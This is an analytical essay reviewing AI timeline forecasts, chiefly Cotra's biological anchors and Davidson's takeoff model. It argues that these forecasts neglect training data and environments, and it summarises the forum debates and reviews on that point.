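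In her report's replies to objections, Cotra gave further reasons to expect that environments would take little compute to run. Several intelligent agents can share a world, and all of them can be copies of the model in training, so their computation is already in the total. She also thought that some abstract mathematical environments might need very little compute and still be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. She thought text, code, images, audio and video were probably enough to train TAI anyway, though she was not confident of this.

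Cotra's expectation looks reasonable for the neural network anchors. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that the recommended hardware for Minecraft performs about 5×10¹¹ FLOP per second. Her brain-scale model performs 10¹⁶, or 20,000 times as much. The environment would have to be far more detailed than Minecraft to double the compute used in training, and more detailed still if many copies of the model shared it.

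### Why the evolution anchor is harder to defend

The comparison reverses for the evolution anchor, which Cotra based on an "average ancestor" about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. The hardware that runs Minecraft performs 50 million times as much. Many worms can share one world, but Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ were alive at any time. If the world used as much computation as all their brains, each worm's surroundings would get only 10,000 FLOP per second.

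Cotra knew her figure might leave out some of evolution's computation. Simulating the DNA of early animals, for instance, might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. But engineers could probably find methods that need much less computation than natural selection. She left the anchor unchanged, which she called "an easy fudge" to make up for the possible omissions. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

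In the forum discussion of the evolution anchor, one commenter objected that its environment would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. Another replied that the environment might still account for no larger a share of the total computation. The anchor allows so much computation that a model could play fairly simple games for a very long time. The first commenter agreed that both possibilities were plausible.

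Someone else suggested that existing data could replace a complex environment almost for free. The objection was that stored data cannot respond to what an agent does. A million recorded chess games do not show what would have happened after a move nobody made. To replace a responsive environment, developers would have to anticipate the agent's possible actions and store a result for each.

One participant also doubted that brains and environment can be separated so neatly. Simple organisms and immune systems solve difficult problems without neurons. If a simulation treats only neurons as part of the animal, the environment has to include everything else the body does.

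### The 2023 review

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the missing computation during a two-month mentorship programme, starting from the argument of Nuño Sempere, who had written the forum post. They found no obvious way to express the environment in FLOP, because nature did not produce it by performing arithmetic. They also could not tell how much more computation existing simulations would need if they had many more interacting parts. They spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, without much success.

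They gave up on that estimate and collected other people's criticisms of the anchor, with the size of each effect where they could find one. The estimates that bear on the environment are very far apart:

| What the estimate includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's original figure, for brains only | 10⁴¹ |
| Minecraft's hardware running for a billion years | 5×10²⁷ extra |
| A weather supercomputer running for a billion years | At least 4×10²⁹ extra |
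| Computation that Earth's energy supply could have powered | 10⁴⁵ |
| Every atom in ten billion people, times a million for the rest of nature | 10⁶⁰ |

Adding the Minecraft and weather figures would not noticeably change Cotra's total. The figures are based on hardware running at full capacity, so they overstate how much computation those programs use. But neither program simulates the bodies and surroundings of 10²¹ worms, so the figures are weak evidence of how much computation simulating evolution would need.

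The atomic estimate comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who assumed one FLOP per second for each atom. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was probably much too low, because atoms affect one another, so the computation needed grows faster than the number of atoms. They also found the factor of a million arbitrary and doubted that every atom in a human body had mattered for intelligence.

Ege Erdil estimated evolution's computation from the energy Earth receives, without simulating anything in detail. The estimate uses Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 3 kelvin, the energy Earth receives in a year could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits. Erdil then reduced this figure because Earth is about a hundred times warmer, physical systems use far more energy than the minimum, most of the energy does not go into evolution, and one FLOP takes 100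 to 1,000 erasures. This left about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt preferred this method to Cotra's, but they noted that it probably still leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Simulating a process on a computer may take more energy than the process itself uses, so Earth's energy budget does not set an upper limit on the computation needed to simulate Earth. For example, a detailed simulation of water running downhill could occupy a supercomputer.

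The 2020 report also reviewed an argument by Jennifer Lin, who thought that rerunning evolution would require a complex environment, a sufficiently wide range of possible brain designs, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the world. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin did not expect the environment to be a technological obstacle. She thought running it could take a significant fraction of the total computation, but gave no figure.

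Part of the disagreement comes from two different uses of the anchor, which Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish. It can be used to estimate what evolution took to produce human intelligence, or what people would need to produce it by a similar process with modern technology. Someone who trusts the anchor because evolution is known to have worked has to include whatever parts of the environment made it work. If 10⁴¹ FLOP is instead treated as the available compute, people can use it for a much larger model in a simpler world, but then evolution no longer guarantees success. A smaller simulated Earth also lacks that guarantee, which is one reason Ahuja and Schmidt stopped trying to design one.

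Finally, they replaced Erdil's assumptions about energy efficiency with measurements of human biology. Using the brain's efficiency gave 6×10⁴⁰ FLOP, and using the whole body's gave 2×10⁴⁰. They proposed the lower figure, a fifth of Cotra's original estimate, as a new upper limit. Like Erdil's figure, it excludes the computation needed to simulate the environment, so it does not address Sempere's objection.

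## Whether money for computation also buys data

Leaving the supply of data out of a forecast does little harm if any developer who can afford the computation can also afford the data. Readers of Cotra's forecast argued about this online from 2021 onwards. Karnofsky, who had done much to publicise the forecast, granted most of the objection but still found the forecast's dates reasonable.

### A change of wording

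Karnofsky first described the forecast as assuming that paying for the training computation "would be enough to develop transformative AI". He then objected that developers might find it too difficult to give the model enough tries at the key task.

A commenter thought this made the forecast sound more reckless than it was. Cotra had assumed that computation is the bottleneck, which is a weaker claim than that computation is all a developer needs. She forecast that by about 2025 companies would be willing to spend a billion dollars or more on the computation for one training run. A company with that budget could plausibly also pay for data collection and salaries for at least one transformative task. Many tasks were candidates, including some that would matter only because automating them would quickly lead to more capable AI. A shortage of data or something else would have to block all of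 them for computation not to be the bottleneck.

Karnofsky changed the summary on his own site, where he now writes that Cotra assumes transformative AI "would (likely) follow" if someone could pay for the computation. He also deleted "But in fact" from the start of his objection, but kept the warning about tries. The new wording describes Cotra's assumption more fairly, but the assumption is still about data, because transformative AI is likely to follow only if developers can get the data.

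He agreed with part of the commenter's point about the number of tasks. But he thought AI would have to become far more capable than the systems of 2021 to do any of them. He thought it would probably also have to be quite general, or at least able to learn from much less data.

The commenter tentatively accepted that models as inefficient at learning as those of 2021 would struggle to have such effects. Perhaps quantity could make up for this, if chatbots talked to millions of people every day and learned from the conversations. After asking around, the commenter was less sure what people meant by calling models inefficient. GPT-3 could learn a name that appeared once in its training text, but needed many examples to learn an unfamiliar skill. Another participant suggested that GPT-3 was inefficient in total but efficient on the margin. If so, a developer with a well-trained model may need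 to buy only a little data for each new task.

### The objection from missing datasets

The longer exchange took place under Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had argued that comparisons with biology are of little use in predicting when AGI will arrive. For example, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should expect AGI in the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI improved steadily as it used more power, its power use were just approaching the brain's, and no better measure were available. He thought computation was the better measure.

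The commenter greghb, whose side of the exchange appears in *All of greghb's Comments + Replies*, thought the comparison with power pointed to a real weakness. A forecast based on one input is useful only if that input accounts for enough of what could hold up progress, and he believed datasets and environments accounted for too much of it. He warned that his work on tests for language models might have made the problem look harder to him.

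In his view, GPT-3's developers had been lucky. A model can learn to predict the next word from ordinary text, and people had already written an enormous amount of it, so the developers had an obvious use for more computation. If ordinary text contained too weak a signal, developers would be stuck. A forecast of AGI therefore also needed an estimate of the datasets and environments that AGI requires. He doubted that anyone knew what these looked like, and the only upper bound he could offer was the complete history of the Earth since life began.

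### What a billion dollars would buy

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that developers can usually get more data with more money. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend $1 billion on people, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and collect and select data. A large technology company would also have products and a workforce already gathering data.

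greghb agreed that money buys some kinds of data, such as translated texts and videos with written descriptions. But he thought these were familiar examples because they were easy to make. Data for a transformative task has to contain the general patterns that the task depends on, and it may be hard to create for the same reason that the task is hard to automate.

By Kokotajlo's figures, a billion dollars buys 10,000 years of professional work, or 20 million hours at 2,000 hours a year. The professionals could spend all of that time demonstrating tasks for a model to imitate.

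| Length of one demonstration | Cost of each | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.4 cents | 72 billion |
| 1 hour | $50 | 20 million |
| 1 working year | $100,000 | 10,000 |

End to end, the demonstrations would last about 2,300 years, less than the 3,000 years a person would need to read GPT-3's training text. Under Cotra's scaling rule, a brain-scale model needs 650 trillion examples, however long each one is. Paid demonstrations could supply only a tiny fraction of that. They could still be valuable as a final stage of training for a model that had learned most of what it needed from free text. A given budget buys the fewest demonstrations when each task takes a year, and Cotra thought a model might have to practise such tasks to learn new skills as people do.

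A developer can get much more data for its money by buying something that produces data by itself. Cotra's video game learner needs about 65 billion hours of play. Paying a person $50 an hour to supervise all of it would cost more than $3 trillion, compared with $200 million for the computation. Games don't need that supervision because they keep score automatically. If the developer spent $20 million, a tenth of the computation budget, on games that cost $100,000 each, it would have 200 games, and the model would have to play each one for about 37,000 years. The $200 million already covers the model's computation during that play, but it is much less clear that 200 games would be varied enough to teach a model how to learn a new one.

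Products can also collect data on a scale that paid staff cannot match. If 100 million people talked to an assistant for ten minutes a day, the company would record 60 billion seconds of conversation daily, nearly as much as the 2,000 professionals could demonstrate in five years. But most of it would show what people asked for and whether they liked the answer, and very little would show how a chemist plans a year of experiments.

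A tenth of the computation budget may buy plenty of data for tasks that a program can score, but far too little for tasks in which a person has to demonstrate or judge every attempt. Kokotajlo used that fraction to illustrate what a rich company could do.

### One task out of many

Kokotajlo's argument requires only that money can buy the data for one transformative task. Having several candidate tasks helps a great deal if their data problems are independent. With five tasks and a 30% chance of getting the data for each, the chance of getting it for at least one is 83%. If all five depend on the same missing data, the chance is still 30%.

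greghb suspected that the tasks were closer to the second case. Answering questions includes translation, for instance, because someone can ask how to say a passage in French. If most transformative tasks similarly require general intelligence, a long list of them may amount to one problem under several names. He called this speculative and "far from a tight argument".

Karnofsky doubted the list for a different reason. He wrote in the same thread that if there were five or more independent tasks whose automation would transform the world, it would be hard to explain why transformative events have been so rare in history. He still thought Kokotajlo's point had some merit, because AI would not have to replicate everything people can do.

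Kokotajlo answered that nobody had shown that every such task needs hard-to-get data. In his view, people knew only that the data had been too hard to get with the effort made so far, and a little more effort might be enough. This is a fair reply to the claim that the data cannot be obtained, but it includes no estimate of how long obtaining the data would take, which a forecast needs.

### Whether computation had been the scarce input

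Kokotajlo also appealed to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computation have tended to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Most of the people he trusted on the subject thought computation was the main bottleneck.

A contributor to *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, an online discussion of the same issue, gave more specific evidence. GPT-3's developers had not struggled to collect text, and training did not cover all of it even once. OpenAI's Universe, a platform that let AI systems practise on a large collection of games and websites, had failed for reasons other than a lack of tasks. New datasets, such as ImageNet's labelled photographs, had sometimes led to sudden progress, but researchers usually already had harder datasets when models mastered one. The contributor doubted that many reinforcement learning researchers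 would name a shortage of unsolved environments as their biggest problem. In that field, more computation also means more data, because the model can practise for longer.

This is good evidence about the period around 2020, when models could not yet master the environments they had. It is weaker evidence about a later period when computation is plentiful, because extra computation produces more play in an existing game, but someone still has to build new environments.

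greghb thought that people on the forum overrated computation compared with researchers who worked on language. Many of those researchers believed that their tests had little to do with useful tasks, so that a higher score might mean nothing. This matters for training as well as for testing, because developers need some measure of success to train a model towards.

Kokotajlo suggested that the accuracy of next-word prediction could serve as that measure. greghb replied that the essay Kokotajlo had cited for this relied on two small experiments, with 8 and 24 data points, that compared prediction accuracy with how human the output seemed to people. He accepted that a model could learn grammar from text, since grammar helps it predict nearly every sentence. He was less sure about physics. Being able to do the exercises in a physics textbook helps a model predict the answers at the back, but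 he could not tell whether there was enough such text to teach it physics, and he doubted that GPT-3 was learning any.

Later language models learned to solve difficult physics problems, so on this point greghb was too pessimistic about what developers could achieve. But this doesn't show that ordinary text was enough, because developers had by then added other kinds of training.

### Humans as evidence that little data is enough

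People become generally intelligent with ordinary life experience and some books and conversation. Kokotajlo took this as proof that a mind can do without vast amounts of special data, and he expected that AI might eventually do the same. greghb objected that evolution had prepared the brain before birth. Cotra's forecast assumes a transformer, the type of network used for GPT-3. A transformer starts with random parameters and learns much less from a lifetime of experience than an infant does.

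Kokotajlo doubted that developers would have to repeat evolution to get around this. He thought they might study the brain and copy its design, or find that much of its complexity was unnecessary. greghb did not rule this out, but pointed out that it was a forecast of better algorithms and no longer a defence of the claim that computation was what was missing. Karnofsky sided with greghb. He guessed that a simple network would need extensive training before it could learn like a person, but added that some AI scientists believe the opposite.

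Cotra allowed for Kokotajlo's possibility in her lifetime anchor, which has a weight of only 5%. She suggested that researchers might build in some of what babies seem to be born with, such as an intuitive grasp of physics and a readiness to learn language. If Kokotajlo is right, the training run would also need far less computation, so that anchor should have more weight and the forecast date should be earlier. His argument is therefore a poor reason to keep the computation totals of the larger anchors while dismissing the data they require.

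Another commenter, jacob_cannell, proposed on these grounds to replace much of the framework with a forecast that tracks how quickly AI is becoming more efficient in its use of data and energy, and estimates when it will match the brain.

### Whether the 10% already covers data

Kokotajlo argued that Cotra had already allowed for data constraints. She had put 10% of her probability outside the anchors, which he read as the chance that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020, "not even 10^70 flops". The two explanations he could think of were a crucial design that no search would find and an extremely strong data bottleneck. He assigned about half of the 10% to data and invited greghb to raise the 10% in Cotra's spreadsheet to 25% if he thought it too low.

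This does not match the report's wording, since Cotra estimated the 10% assuming that the data and environments were available. The 10⁷⁰ figure is also Kokotajlo's. Cotra had no way to estimate how far above the evolution anchor the requirement would be. She drew a curve for it on her chart, but called it a dummy that is not used to calculate the dates.

Readers can still use the spreadsheet as Kokotajlo suggested, but the result is crude. Raising the 10% to 25% and reducing the anchors' weights in proportion multiplies every probability by five sixths. The chance of TAI by 2052 falls from 50% to about 42%, and the chance by 2036 falls from 15% to 12.5%. A data shortage that developers gradually overcome should reduce the 2036 figure by a larger proportion than the 2052 figure.

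In a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra wrote that her model probably overestimates the chance of TAI in the very short term, such as by 2025. Datasets, safety testing or regulation could delay a project that had enough computation, because a few years is not long to build the necessary infrastructure. For dates as far off as 2075, she expected the model to underestimate the chance, since researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

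### Karnofsky's concession and the argument from time

Karnofsky largely agreed with greghb. He considered datasets and environments "plausible as a major blocker" and thought the report "would be a lot stronger if it had more to say about this". He ranked this among the most compelling objections to the forecast, above the points Yudkowsky had focused on. He added that he had held these views when Cotra was drafting the report.

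Kokotajlo also wanted a version of the model with explicit data requirements and considered it a fairly high priority, though he did not think the data problem was especially hard.

Karnofsky was still sympathetic to the report's dates. He thought computation remained an important bottleneck, and expected that if data became the bottleneck instead, developers would put their money and effort into data. They would have several decades to solve the problem. The internet would keep growing, and companies could record researchers, contractors and volunteers at work, or design products such as voice assistants like Siri to collect data. Automating science and engineering might be transformative by itself, and much of that work leaves a digital record. Like Cotra, he also thought developers might reproduce the challenge of human competition by having AIs compete, without having to simulate how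 our ancestors found food, though he expected the competition to take a lot of computation.

Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* gave TAI a 50% chance by 2060, partly because developers would have 40 years to deal with obstacles other than computation. For 2036, he thought 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments, even with plenty of computation. This was one of his reasons for rejecting probabilities above 50% for that date, although he also rejected anything below 10%.

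His defence is therefore weaker for forecasts with earlier dates. Newer figures for algorithmic progress move the date for AGI in Davidson's model to 2030, which removes most of the time developers were supposed to have to solve the data problem. Hiring can't fully make up for this. Kokotajlo's 2,000 professionals would need five years, so a company that waited until it could afford the computation would get its data five years late. To avoid the delay, it would have to start collecting data well before it knew exactly what the model needed.

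greghb raised a further difficulty. He had seen very little progress on datasets for language in the previous ten years, and asked how anyone could forecast when a flat line would turn upwards. Kokotajlo asked whether he therefore expected AGI to be 50 years away. greghb admitted that he had not worked out how to include data in a timeline, though he might end up with an even longer one.

As a starting point, one commenter suggested that forecasters list the tasks a typical person can do, use developmental psychology to find the smallest set of experiences a person needs to learn each one, and then ask why AI cannot yet learn it. The problem is a data shortage only if the training data lacks those experiences; the data might exist while the network design or the budget is inadequate. The method would still have to allow for greghb's point that a network may need far more experience than a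 person.

### What developers have bought since

Developers have since begun to spend money in the ways Kokotajlo predicted. The expert demonstrations and training environments that Forethought describes fit his prediction that companies would hire professionals to produce training material. They also fit greghb's claim that naturally occurring text would not be enough, since developers would have little reason to pay specialists if it were.

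An expert's demonstration provides one attempt at a task, and the next attempt costs as much again. An environment costs money to build, but a model can then practise in it as often as the developer can afford to run it. Environments are therefore better suited to work such as programming, where tests can check the result automatically. To train a model to manage a company or run a long experiment, a developer has to find a cheap way to judge the outcome or pay for judgement each time.

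Another limit of expert data, which Forethought also considers, is that specialists can't demonstrate how to do something better than any human can. Paying for more of their time doesn't remove that limit. Overall, Forethought thinks data bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but would not prevent one. Even a delay matters for a forecast of dates, and we can't work out its length from Cotra's computation total or from the assumption that money will buy the data.

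## How the 2023 takeoff model leaves data out

Unlike Cotra, Davidson allowed for AI speeding up its own development. He calculated the effect with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model, which tracks chips, algorithms, workers and money, but not data. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs.

### One step of the simulation

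Each step starts with the largest training run that developers carry out at that date. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, calculates the run's effective compute from three quantities:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

"Software" measures the quality of algorithms as the number of FLOP a developer would have needed with 2020 algorithms to get the same result as one FLOP now. A developer that spends $100 billion on a training run, at 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar and with software at 100, gets 10³² FLOP of effective compute.

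This one number sets the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson interpolated between his best guesses of 10³² effective FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post introducing the draft. The model's code also extends the curve below 20%:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective FLOP needed |
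|---|---|
| 5% | 4×10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4×10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5×10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

To replace the people who do a task, developers also need enough computation to run many copies of the AI. Davidson found that this requirement rarely held automation back.

Automation then raises output. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each task. AI can soon do far more of its half than people ever did, which raises output further, though the tasks left to people limit the gain. Davidson estimated that automating half of all tasks would multiply total output by 2 to 8, and that automating 20% would multiply it by 1.2 to 2. He applied the same reasoning to research on chips and algorithms. Higher output also leaves more money for training runs.

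These gains change all three quantities. Suppose that a year after the 10³² run, software is twice as efficient, a dollar buys 50% more FLOP and spending has doubled. Effective compute is then six times as high, and on the best-guess curve AI can perform about a third of tasks. Research now gets more help from AI than it did when AI could perform 20% of tasks, so progress speeds up again.

Human investment also grows faster once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, the point at which Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to its potential. Leaving aside any help from AI, he expected the inputs to grow like this from then on:

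| Input | Expected growth |
|---|---|
| Software | Doubles about every 2.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles about every 3 years at first, then faster |
| Share of the world's AI computation in the largest run | Triples every year until it reaches a limit |
| World spending on AI computation | Doubles about every 3 years |
| Data | Not in the model |

### Where a data term would go

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* defines the model's three production functions, which are formulas for how much a given set of inputs can produce. They cover goods and services, chip research and algorithm research. Each uses capital (such as machines and buildings), labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general measure of productivity. Their results determine how much capital, computation and automation the next step starts with. None of them uses data as an input, and the model has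 no function for producing data.

The model could account for data when it converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can automate. In the simplest version, that share would depend on either the effective compute developers could afford or the largest run for which they had suitable data, whichever was smaller. A developer with enough money for 10³⁴ effective FLOP but only enough data for 10³² could then automate only 20% of tasks, whereas the actual model puts that developer above 50%.

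A fuller version of the model would also need a production function for data. People and AI would write demonstrations, build environments and check results, and developers would have to split their budgets between this work and computation. By Davidson's reasoning about automation, AI that could do half of the work would at least double the amount of data produced. But a shortage of robots or laboratories could still limit the supply of some kinds of data. Davidson guessed that a similar limit applies to the whole economy, where even unlimited AGIs would raise world output only about sixfold if nobody built more equipment.

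When asked online how he had modelled constraints such as the cost of energy, silicon and data, Davidson replied that trends in FLOP per dollar implicitly covered energy and silicon. He said he had not modelled data costs, "which feels like a significant limitation". In the model, more expensive chips delay the simulated date for AGI because a dollar buys fewer FLOP, but more expensive expert demonstrations have no effect on the date.

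Davidson (2024) counted data quality as part of software progress in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, so the model's software term may still capture some of the benefit of better data.

### The requirement from the 2020 report

The figure of 10³⁶ FLOP comes from Cotra's forecast. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson took her median for TAI as 10³⁵ and multiplied it by ten because he expected AGI to be harder. For the 10,000 simulations, he raised her whole distribution by the same factor.

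Davidson described the requirement as the amount of computation experts in 2020 would have needed to train AGI, given two to five years to experiment and design the training run. Cotra had made nearly the same claim about TAI, but assumed that the researchers had as much training data as they wanted. Davidson's description omits this assumption, although his number depends on it.

Davidson does mention data in a footnote to the full report, as an example of an input that Cotra's forecast leaves out. He calls the forecast "conservative" for this reason. Elsewhere he uses that word for assumptions that make progress slower, but leaving out a necessary input makes the forecast date too early. He seems to have swapped "conservative" with "aggressive", which he uses in the same sentence for the possibility that many cheaper systems could together achieve AGI sooner than one large model.

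Davidson also lowered the probability that AGI needs more computation than the evolution anchor, from Cotra's 10% to 4%. Kokotajlo had interpreted about half of that 10% as an allowance for a data bottleneck. On that reading, less than half of the original allowance remains.

Cotra's condition also covers more in Davidson's model than in hers, which required data for one transformative model. Davidson subtracted the effective FLOP gap from the AGI requirement to get the requirement for automating 20% of tasks, then derived the rest of the curve from those two points. His model therefore requires developers to have the right data for every level of automation by the time they can afford the computation.

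Leaving data out affects the order in which AI learns to do different jobs in the model, where tasks that need less computation always come first. Davidson's definition of a cognitive task includes everything a plumber's brain does at work, such as interpreting what the plumber sees and hears and choosing the next action second by second. These tasks might take less computation than advanced mathematics, but AI could still learn them later if nobody had recorded enough plumbers at work.

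### Data assumptions inside the gap

Although the model has no data term, assumptions about data influenced Davidson's estimate of the gap between 20% and 100% of tasks. Cotra's horizon length was one line of evidence. If a model can learn 20% of tasks with feedback every ten seconds but needs month-long data points to learn them all, the difference in horizon alone makes the gap more than five orders of magnitude. In a more extreme example from the full report, the horizon grows from one second to one year, or about 30 million seconds, which makes the gap more than 7.5 orders of magnitude.

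As in Cotra's formula, the extra computation pays for processing the longer data points, not for obtaining them.

Davidson similarly compared AlphaStar with GPT-1, an early language model of about the same size. AlphaStar took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train. A reviewer pointed out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that this difference might be in addition to the gap between easy and hard language tasks. If each gap is at least four orders of magnitude, the training computation for the easiest language task and the hardest task that requires reinforcement learning could differ by more than eight orders of magnitude. For most jobs, developers would also have to build an environment for the model to practise in.

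The estimate from brains also depends on an assumption about data. Davidson extrapolated from the link between brain size and IQ to estimate that a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 IQ points, which seemed enough to cross the gap. If a model ten times larger also needs ten times as much data, training takes a hundred times the computation, so the gap is two orders of magnitude. If the larger brain learns from the same lifetime of experience, it needs only ten times the computation, so the gap is one order of magnitude.

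The reviewer saw some evidence that data grows with brain size across species. Animals with more neurons in the cortex take longer to reach a particular stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist. Cats have about 250 million of these neurons and reach the stage in two weeks, while humans have 16.3 billion and take eight months. The reviewer described the ratio as nearly constant, at two weeks per billion neurons, but the same figures give eight weeks per billion for cats. The number of neurons rises 65-fold from cats to humans, while the time rises only about 17-fold.

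The reviewer knew of no such evidence for differences between people, so thought the estimate from human brains should be cut from two orders of magnitude to one. The reviewer also asked Davidson to explain what counts as training data for a brain. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so an error of one order of magnitude changes the length of takeoff by two years. The effect on his best guess would be smaller, because brains were only part of his evidence.

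### What Davidson said about the omission

Davidson writes in his summary that the framework "models software and compute as inputs to AI development, but not data/environments". He lists this omission as the first limitation in the slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*

Davidson wrote that takeoff could be slower if the supply of data took a long time to grow, or faster if it grew quickly. He suggested that a more comprehensive framework might use a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more computation or more and better data and environments. Rising investment and automation by AI would increase the supply of data, as they do the supply of computation. But he noted that the amount of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

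He also made a rough allowance for data in his personal estimate. He expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations because of delays in using AI for AI research, delays in moving workers to new tasks, and tedious work such as gathering data. He did not say how much of the 30% was for data, but even all of it would add less than a year to a three-year takeoff.

This adjustment barely shows in Davidson's personal median, which is 3 years compared with 2.9 in the simulations, because he also gave more probability to a sudden jump in AI's abilities that would make takeoff very short. The difference is clearer for long takeoffs. He gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of more than 20 years, whereas 10% of the simulations took more than 12.5 years.

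### Why takeoff could be slower or faster

Takeoff is the interval between two dates, so the effect of a data shortage depends on which date it delays more.

Suppose developers can afford the computation for 20% of tasks in 2030 and for all tasks in 2035. If they have plenty of data for the first 20% but can't collect enough for the remaining tasks until 2042, takeoff lasts 12 years instead of five.

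A faster takeoff doesn't have to mean an earlier AGI. Suppose a data shortage keeps AI from performing even the first 20% of tasks until 2039, while computation continues to grow. Somebody then finds a cheap way to build realistic simulations of almost any job, and AI can perform all tasks by 2040. Takeoff lasts only one year, but AGI arrives five years later than it would have with enough data.

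Data could also bring AGI forward if developers can use it in place of computation, as Davidson's FLOP-data gap allows. In his simplest calculation, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross at half an order of magnitude a year. Suppose that the combined gap is six orders of magnitude, that an order of magnitude of data counts for as much as one of computation, and that computation grows at the same rate as before:

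| Growth of data | Combined growth per year | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 years | 0.6 orders of magnitude | 10 years |
| Doubles every 1.2 years | 0.75 | 8 years |
| Grows tenfold every year | 1.5 | 4 years |

In this example, data has to double every 1.2 years for takeoff to last as long as it does in the calculation without data. The result depends heavily on the size of the combined gap, which nobody has measured, and on how easily computation and data can replace each other. If a task needs a fixed minimum of data, more computation can't make up for having less than that.

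The growth rate probably differs between kinds of data. People have been writing for thousands of years, so doubling the world's stock of good text would take an enormous effort, but a company with a thousand hours of robot recordings could double its collection by recording another thousand. A small dataset can grow very quickly once somebody pays for it, though it may also need to grow the most.

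### Using computation to represent a shortage

Users of the model can try to represent a lack of data by raising the amount of computation that AGI requires. Suppose the first 20% of tasks have enough data but the hardest ones do not. A user might leave the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and raise the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP. This widens the gap between the two requirements from four orders of magnitude to seven.

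But the code also uses the gap to calculate the requirements for less than 20% of tasks. Widening the gap therefore reduces the computation needed for the easiest tasks, and the requirement for 6% of tasks falls to about a tenth of its previous value. One critic made the same change to represent a greater need for reinforcement learning, and found that investment started to rise about two and a half years earlier. A user who meant to make the last tasks harder would also bring forward the rise in investment, which speeds up progress on everything else.

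The same critic described a case that the model can't represent, in which AI quickly learns the easy tasks but a shortage of high-quality data holds up the others. Disappointed investors then spend less, which delays AGI further. Takeoff is long even though AGI doesn't need an especially large amount of computation. Davidson had argued that takeoff would last more than ten years only if AGI was very hard to develop, which in his model means that it needs a lot of computation. He acknowledged that he had not modelled companies' incentives to invest. Once investors in the simulation wake up to AI's potential, investment follows growth rates that he chose in advance, whether or not AI has met their expectations.

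### Kannegieter's review

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)*, Trent Kannegieter gave five reasons to expect AGI later than Davidson did, the first of which was data. He accepted that automation would speed up research and investment, but objected that the formula for effective compute leaves out the quality of datasets and developers' continued access to them.

Kannegieter thought both could get worse. AI-generated text was spreading across the web, and models trained on the output of earlier models can lose rare but important information. He compared this to photographing a photograph. If each copy keeps 90% of the detail, less than half remains after seven copies. Asking people for new data might not solve the problem, because one study estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had used language models to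 do the work.

The photograph comparison fits a developer who trains each model only on the unfiltered output of the last one. Developers can also add new human data and discard bad output, which a chain of photographs does not allow. AI has continued to improve rapidly since the review, even as AI-generated text has spread, so this effect has not stopped progress.

His other main concern was copyright. He expected large technology companies to treat fines as a cost of business, but a court could do more damage by banning the use of a dataset or of the models trained on it. Such a ruling would immediately reduce the supply of data without changing anything in Davidson's equation.

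The model has no setting for data, and Kannegieter estimated only that the threats to data could delay AI by "years". He could be more precise about another objection, that researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts more than Davidson assumed, because the model has a setting for it. Changing that setting moved the date for full automation from 2040 to 2045.

Davidson agreed about the direction of the effect but said that AI-generated data might eventually be better than random text from the internet. Kannegieter answered that such data would have to get individual facts right and also match the real-world distribution of cases. A model could produce a million correct descriptions of common illnesses, and they could still be poor training material for a doctor who has to recognise rare ones.

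### Robots, specialists and programmers

Another commenter on Kannegieter's review thought that developers already had more data and computation than they could use well, and that they needed better algorithms instead. The commenter expected early AI assistants to help researchers find new designs that would need much less data and computation. Kannegieter agreed that such a breakthrough would reduce the need for data, but he thought it was still one or two major discoveries away. He also said that a shortage of good data was already limiting progress in robotics and in the teaching of specialised knowledge.

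Directing a robot or a repair counts as cognitive work under Davidson's definition, so a lack of robotics data could delay the date when AI can perform 100% of tasks. It would slow research on algorithms much less, because that research needs no robots. A lack of specialised knowledge could be more serious if it included chip design or AI research, because automating that work speeds up AI progress in the simulation.

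The reviewer who commented on brain data was optimistic about automating AI research. Much of this research is programming, and the reviewer wrote that developers can generate training data for it "without limit" because a computer can sometimes check whether code is correct. Researchers also have many benchmarks for measuring progress. The reviewer argued that if AI learns to do this work early, the model overestimates how long takeoff will last.

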